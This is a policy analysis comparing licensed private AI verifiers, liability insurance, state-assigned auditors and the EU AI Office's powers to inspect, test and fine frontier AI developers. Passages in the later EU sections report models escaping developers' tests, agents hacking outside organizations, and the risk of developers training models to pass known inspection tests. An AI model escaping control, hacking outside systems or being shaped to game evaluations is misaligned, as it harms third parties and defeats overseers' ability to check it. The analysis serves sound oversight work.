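**Immunity.** Victims of an AI catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO that had assessed the model only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property could not sue at all. A nonprofit like METR could not survive a lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster, and few organizations would take the work without protection. But immunity also removes one of the main reasons for IVOs to be careful.

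The remaining threat to an IVO is losing its license. This would happen if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended a proper fix and been ignored. The rule rewards IVOs for reporting problems, but also for listing every weakness they can think of, so that any problem found later is already in the report. The bill bans IVOs from knowingly making false statements but sets no fine for it, so an official who caught a minor lie would have to choose between revoking the IVO's license and doing nothing.

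The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress each year on how many independent verification organizations (IVOs) exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the AI industry. The GAO, which criticized the nuclear regulator over the Davis-Besse plant, does not answer to the Commerce Department, so it could notice if the Under Secretary was licensing IVOs with close ties to developers. It would not have to re-examine individual audits, however, and could only recommend changes.

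Under the bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers, which would help if federal officials did not want to act. But states could not set their own rules for developers on catastrophic risk disclosure, audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Illinois's audits might never begin, and California could not enact its November proposal for continuous verification. Illinois's law takes a gentler approach to overlapping rules, letting a developer comply by meeting a federal standard if that standard includes equivalent audits.

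### An unfunded office and Anthropic's alternative

Critics of the FRONTIER Act point out that it creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The bill provides no budget and no special authority to hire experts at competitive salaries, although an earlier draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and could charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them.

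The lack of money could stop the system from starting. The largest developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. If the office never licensed anyone, the duty would never begin, but the bill would still block the states from acting. A small change to the bill's fee clause would help. Congress could require each large developer to pay its share of the cost of running the entire law, as Illinois does under its Act.

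Anthropic has circulated a different bill in Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, 2026, and The Next Web described the reaction in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order afterward. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

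A license gives an evaluator something to lose besides its reputation if it hides a finding. Reputation alone is a weak deterrent because the public rarely learns enough about a confidential review to damage it. In the earlier calculation, a license worth $200 million was not enough by itself to make collusion unprofitable at any ordinary rate of re-checks, and removing the license would make the problem worse. Licensing does have drawbacks. An administration could use it to shut out evaluators it disliked, and small research groups lack the time and lawyers needed to get a license. Giving evaluators a right to appeal to a court when the government refuses or revokes a license would be a safer response to the risk of political abuse than abandoning licenses.

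### The case for licensed private verifiers

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield calls the general idea "regulatory markets". A government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued for a version he calls "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned it into model legislation and was the source of SB 813, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026).

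LawAI disagrees with supporters of private verifiers on the design but summarizes their reasons fairly. Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that rules fixed in advance cannot keep up with the technology. They argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition gives them a reason to improve their methods. A verifier that found a cheaper way to test for a dangerous capability could win clients without lowering the standard, while a government laboratory might keep using the old test for years.

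Competition works this way only if the government can tell a good verifier from a bad one. In road safety or pollution control, it could count crashes or measure pollution in rivers, but AI catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose that developers overseen by a strict verifier have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and those overseen by a lax one have a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years there is still a 90% chance that the lax verifier's clients have had no disaster, so its record would probably look as good as the strict one's. Its clients would also have had faster approvals, which would give other developers a reason to switch to it.

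This is why LawAI objects to letting developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Supporters can reply that licensing prevents the worst conduct, that developers want credible certificates, and that public companies also pay their auditors. The accounting comparison supports the objection at least as much as the reply, since it took a permanent inspector of auditors to find out how often audits fell short. A developer that wants credibility may also be content with a lenient review from a well-known verifier.

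Government agencies can be lenient too, as the Federal Aviation Administration was with Boeing. How inspectors and auditors are paid and appointed therefore matters more than whether they are public or private.

### Making insurers bear the loss

LawAI's alternative is compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would want an accurate assessment of the risk because they pay the claims if they wrongly cover a model, whereas an auditor who wrongly approves one keeps its fee. Insurers could charge careless developers more, demand access as a condition of cover, and refuse anyone whose safeguards were too weak. A developer that every insurer refused could not legally operate.

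Higher premiums alone would do little to stop developers from skipping tests. In the earlier example, skipping a test adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. If the law requires $10 billion of cover, the insurer expects to lose an extra $10 million and raises the premium by about that much. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but a developer that gains $300 million by skipping the test will still choose to pay the higher premium. Requiring $1 trillion of cover would make the premium reflect the full expected harm, but it is hard to imagine insurers with enough capital to offer it.

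Insurers' power to refuse cover is more promising, but it depends on their judging the risk correctly. Car insurers can draw on millions of past accidents, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. Insurers model some rare events, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, in order to cover them, but AI systems are harder to model because their design can change several times a year. If the true chance of a $10 billion claim is 1 in 100 a year, a careful insurer needs at least $100 million a year in premiums. A rival that puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 can offer the same cover for $10 million, and it will probably go ten years without paying a claim. Because the developer chooses its insurer, competition could favor those that underestimate the risk here too.

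The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, plant operators must carry private insurance, and the law limits their total liability because no insurer would cover the worst accident. Since the 1970s, all operators have also had to contribute if the damage from an accident at any plant exceeds its private insurance, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. A similar pool could work for half a dozen AI developers, although they might use concern about a rival's safety to slow that rival down.

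Insurance is likely to work best for smaller accidents, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems. These happen often enough for insurers to learn from them and cost little enough for insurers to cover. The safeguards that prevent them, such as better monitoring of agents, should also reduce the chance of more serious accidents. Insurance is therefore a useful addition to audits, but replacing audits with it would leave the largest risks to insurers, which are least able to estimate them. A regulator would also see insurers' findings only if the law required insurers to share them.

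### Fees from a common pool, assignment by the state

A legislature could also keep the auditors but have a public body assign them, with their pay coming from pooled fees, as in the Gujarat experiment. Illinois already charges every large developer a share of its administrative costs. To adopt this system, it would need to add the cost of the audits to that charge and replace the duty to hire an auditor with a duty to admit the one assigned.

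Developers would object to opening their most valuable secrets to auditors they did not choose. The concern is reasonable, particularly when an auditor also works for a rival. A law could let a developer reject one proposed auditor each time if it gave written reasons, which the regulator would publish. That would protect the developer from a serious conflict of interest without letting it search for the most lenient auditor.

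Political interference is a harder problem. An official who assigns auditors could send a hostile one to a company that had criticized the government, or an easy one to a company that had donated to the right campaign. Random assignment among qualified auditors would prevent this, but it would sometimes send a biology specialist to a company whose main weakness is computer security. The body that runs the draw could reduce such mismatches by choosing only the lead auditor at random and letting the lead bring in specialists.

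An auditor with guaranteed work also has less reason to try hard. Competition for clients rewards speed and politeness more than thoroughness, but it does punish auditors who do nothing at all. Pooled payment therefore requires a funded public body to re-check the audits. Licensed verifiers also require one, as does compulsory insurance to a lesser extent, because the regulator must make sure that insurers could pay. Every form of private oversight requires the government to build some expertise of its own.

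On balance, pooled fees and state assignment of auditors look like the best option for the yearly compliance audit. The work is similar from one developer to the next, so developers have little need to choose their own auditor. The case is weaker for adequacy assessments, where a verifier may need years to learn a company's systems. For those, a developer might choose a licensed verifier once and then be unable to dismiss it for a fixed term.

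### Are there enough auditors?

The laws will increase demand for auditors faster than the field has been growing. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit", according to MLex (2026). MultiState estimates that Illinois's 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law will require.

If each of six developers needs ten specialists for continuous assessment, that requires 60 people with rare skills and no conflicts of interest, at salaries that must compete with the developers' own. By comparison, METR has six people at Anthropic. If only four organizations are competent to lead such an assessment, at least one will have to work for two competing developers.

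The rules on independence could shrink the supply of auditors further. The FRONTIER Act would license only organizations that show they are independent of the AI industry, and it leaves the Under Secretary to define independence. A strict definition might exclude METR because it uses developers' computing credits, while a loose one might admit a firm that earns most of its money from developers. The definition will probably be the most important part of the licensing rules, and the bill gives an unfunded office 180 days to write it.

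The immunity from lawsuits should also attract nonprofits and universities. The bill lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it, so a large accounting firm could handle the records and hire a specialist group to test the models. This would spread scarce expertise, and because subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules, it would not provide a way around the independence test.

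Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to a hearing summary from Citizen Portal. Her objection is reasonable for audits of whether safety measures are adequate, but compliance is easier to check. Compliance audits could start in 2028, with accountants and security auditors doing most of the work and a few AI specialists advising them. Those first audits would also give standard-writers specific problems to address.

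## Direct inspection by the European Commission

Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed private bodies would assess AI developers and report to the government. The European Union gives this job to a public authority, the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Office has had enforcement powers over any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based.

### Four powers

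The powers come from four articles of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI:

- **Documents.** Article 91 lets the Commission request the records that the Act requires a company to keep, and anything else it needs to check compliance.
- **Evaluation.** Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code.
- **Measures.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
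- **Fines.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for companies that break the rules intentionally or negligently.

The same maximum fine applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for those offenses, but Article 101 contains no such tier. A lower maximum would be a serious flaw, because a developer with €50 billion in turnover and something to hide would rather pay €500 million than allow an inspection that could cost it €1.5 billion.

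The Commission defined access broadly in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Inspectors can ask for the model's weights, the servers that run it and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Anthropic gave METR similar access but can withdraw it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the inspectors do. Otherwise the developer could learn which tests they use and train its next model to pass them.

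None of the four articles mentions entering a company's offices or interviewing its staff. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can do both when it investigates certain AI systems, including those a company builds on its own model. Officials could therefore question OpenAI's engineers in person when investigating ChatGPT, but would have to request emails and logs in writing if they were investigating its underlying model.

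### From a warning to a fine

Suppose a developer with €50 billion in turnover releases a model in January 2027. The company's tests found no serious hacking ability, but by March outside researchers show that the model can break into the control systems of power plants.

The case could start with the Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at the level of the whole EU. At least a simple majority of members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), so 31 experts would have to vote for it. The case might then go like this:

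| Month | What the Commission does | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| March | Informs the AI Board, where EU countries have seats, and asks the company for its test results by early April | Ask for more time, with reasons |
| April | Consults the Board and orders the company to give two appointed experts access to the model and its weights | Object that the experts are not independent or qualified |
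| June | Reports that the model broke into 30 of 40 simulated plants, and says it plans to order stronger safeguards | Respond, with at least ten working days to do so, or offer commitments of its own |
| July | Orders the safeguards, with a deadline in August | Comply, or risk a fine |
| September | Finds that the company missed the deadline, opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings | Answer in up to 50 pages, with at least 21 days to do so; its outside lawyers can read the Commission's file |
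| November | Fines the company up to €1.5 billion | Appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The ten working days for the hearing come from *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an article of an older product safety law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that the AI Act extends this article to providers of general-purpose models. The Commission can skip the hearing if the matter is urgent.

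In this case the Office did not have to request information first. That step is required only when the Office is checking whether a company complies with the Act, and it can then evaluate the model only if the answers are insufficient. It can go straight to an evaluation when it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. It would probably still ask for information, because the experts need the company's test records to plan their own tests.

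Under Article 93, the Commission can order safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can restrict or recall a model, which is a harsher measure, if it simply finds this necessary and appropriate. It can also act before opening proceedings, for example by keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the Act. A similar power would have helped at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where officials waited for proof. But this urgent procedure does not cover a dangerous model from a company that has followed every rule.

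If the company offers commitments in June, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often promise to change their behavior and avoid a finding of guilt. Vague commitments would let the company avoid a penalty while changing little. The Commission can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments. It has five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, and each new investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

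Eight months is quick for a case like this, but a developer that releases a model about every 110 days would have released two more by November. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a company can similarly say it has shut down the model under investigation and now uses a different one. The Commission should therefore write its orders to cover a company's later models as well.

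### Models that only employees use

It is unclear whether these powers apply to a model that a company uses only internally. Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before the company puts them on the market. According to *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, adds that a company must comply once it markets the model. The recital also exempts a company's own model used in purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

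The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that a provider's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October, an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* gave a narrower account, saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, argue that the rules do not cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not reached a consensus.

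The Office's claim is strongest for a model that the company later sells in the EU, because the Office can then ask for the records of earlier tests. For a model that escapes, the claim rests on the Commission's own reading of the law, which a developer could challenge in court. The claim is weakest for a model that is used only inside the company and does not escape, such as an internal coding assistant. Even then, the Commission could argue that a model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot is essential to that service. Until a court decides, the EU's inspectors may not be able to ask whether a developer tested a model before its staff used it.

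### What companies promise when they sign the Code

The Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Its safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model in addition to their own testing. Signatories are exempt if the model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched for an evaluator and could not find one. Perhaps four firms are competent to do this testing, so a developer could often truthfully say that none was available. The company also chooses its evaluator, as it would in Illinois.

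Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Soares' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply.

Christoph reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories of the Code more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and more detailed questions. Under Article 101, the Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine, which could lower the fine for a company that kept them or raise it for one that broke them.

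A signature is weak evidence of good conduct, however. OpenAI signed, but Soares says it failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Scrutinizing signatories less would also mean scrutinizing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI less, and they build some of the most capable models. The Office would do better to trust companies based on their records, for example by asking fewer questions of developers whose earlier answers proved complete.

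### The first four months

The Office prefers to start informally. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August (August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, August 29 according to Mondaq). One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other covered security, independent outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October it confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic (AWP, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). That month the Scientific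 Panel held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over agents that had hacked outside organizations.

The Office does not appear to have ordered an evaluation or fined anyone yet. Four months is a short time, and in the imagined case above the Office would only have reached the stage of ordering safeguards. But outsiders cannot tell how much its requests have achieved. The Commission says the rules have already forced companies to hand over information, but its spokesman declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express. A regulator that wants companies to believe it will keep inspecting should at least publish how many requests it sent and how many answers were late or incomplete.

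The Office also spent months seeking access to Anthropic's hacking model Mythos before the company agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office could not yet compel companies to share models, but The New Indian Express connects the delay to American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the problem could recur. If American law forbids a company to share a model abroad and European law requires it to, a fine may not get the Office access.

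Politics could weaken the Office further. After the Commission fined Google about $1 billion in July under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. The same official conceded that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology. Developers who expect that hesitation will take the threat of even a large fine less seriously. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade deals, so its staff cannot easily ignore tariff threats. Benifei has asked the Commission to guarantee the Office operational independence.

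### Should the inspectors be public or private?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth covers large online platforms in the EU.

For each regime, they asked how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could get hurt, how costly it is to check a firm's claims and how sensitive the information is. They call the combination of these four factors criticality. They measured each factor with a rough proxy, using the length of the international standards, for example, to measure risk uncertainty. They also recorded how concentrated the market is. They then ranked the regimes and compared the ranking with the share of auditing that public bodies do.

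Public bodies did more of the auditing where criticality and concentration were higher. They were heavily involved in critical industries such as nuclear cybersecurity and aviation. They played a much smaller part in auditing radio devices and company accounts, where the potential harm is lower and there are far more products or firms to check.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking describes what governments do and does not measure whether it works. They classify the government as heavily involved in every step of aircraft audits, but an agency can have the final say on paper while the company does most of the work. For the 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated 79 of 91 certification tasks to Boeing.

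Stein and colleagues advise dividing the work on AI by type of test. Public bodies should take part directly in the most dangerous evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's internals or reveal information that could help an attacker. Private firms, under public oversight, can review a company's governance and security and run tests that need only the access an ordinary user has. For critical work, a government can also appoint outside auditors, who are more independent than auditors the company selects. They suggest paying for these audits and evaluations with a mix of public money and industry fees.

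This is sensible, with one reservation. Stein and colleagues themselves rate information about a developer's security as sensitive, so while a private firm could check that the controls exist, officials or appointed experts should handle the details of how someone might steal the weights.

### Whether the AI Office could do its share

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. The AI Office employs about 125 people, according to The New Indian Express, and they have many other duties. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Assigning the team of eight proposed earlier to each of six frontier developers would take 48 people. The new staff would come close to that number if they did nothing else, but the Office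 also oversees dozens of smaller providers.

Christoph calls the unit that handles the riskiest models small. He cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A levy on developers would also help, and would cost them little. At $500,000 a person, 160 people would cost $80 million a year, or 0.16% of the revenue of a single company that takes in $50 billion.

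Britain began by building expertise, without legal powers to inspect. Its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, grew out of a task force with an initial £100 million and tests models by agreement with developers. It has built enough expertise to run the hacking exercises on GPT-6 Astra described earlier, but a developer can refuse to be tested. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, also began with voluntary agreements, signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Neither arrangement would suit an inspector who suspects that a company is hiding something. But Britain's experience supports Stein and colleagues' view that public bodies build expertise by doing audits, and the AI Office will learn little from reading companies' letters.

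The Office can appoint experts to make up for part of the shortage, but the best-qualified ones may have ties to developers. The Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission can appoint without an open call, includes Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research. METR uses developers' computing credits, and Apollo is working within OpenAI. The Commission's rules require it to consider shared resources and any contracts with AI companies in the previous 12 months, but they do not say which ties disqualify an expert.

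Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Assigning these steps to different people offers a way to use experts with industry ties safely. Experts with ties to OpenAI, for example, could help design tests and even run them on Anthropic's models, while officials and academics without industry ties judge the results. The Office therefore needs enough skilled staff of its own to disagree with the experts it hires.

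The Office should also begin evaluating models before an emergency. The Act allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, which suggests that the Office doesn't have to wait for one. It could announce that it will evaluate one model from each frontier developer every year. Six evaluations a year would give its staff practice, and developers, legislators and the public would notice if an evaluation were dropped because of trade negotiations.
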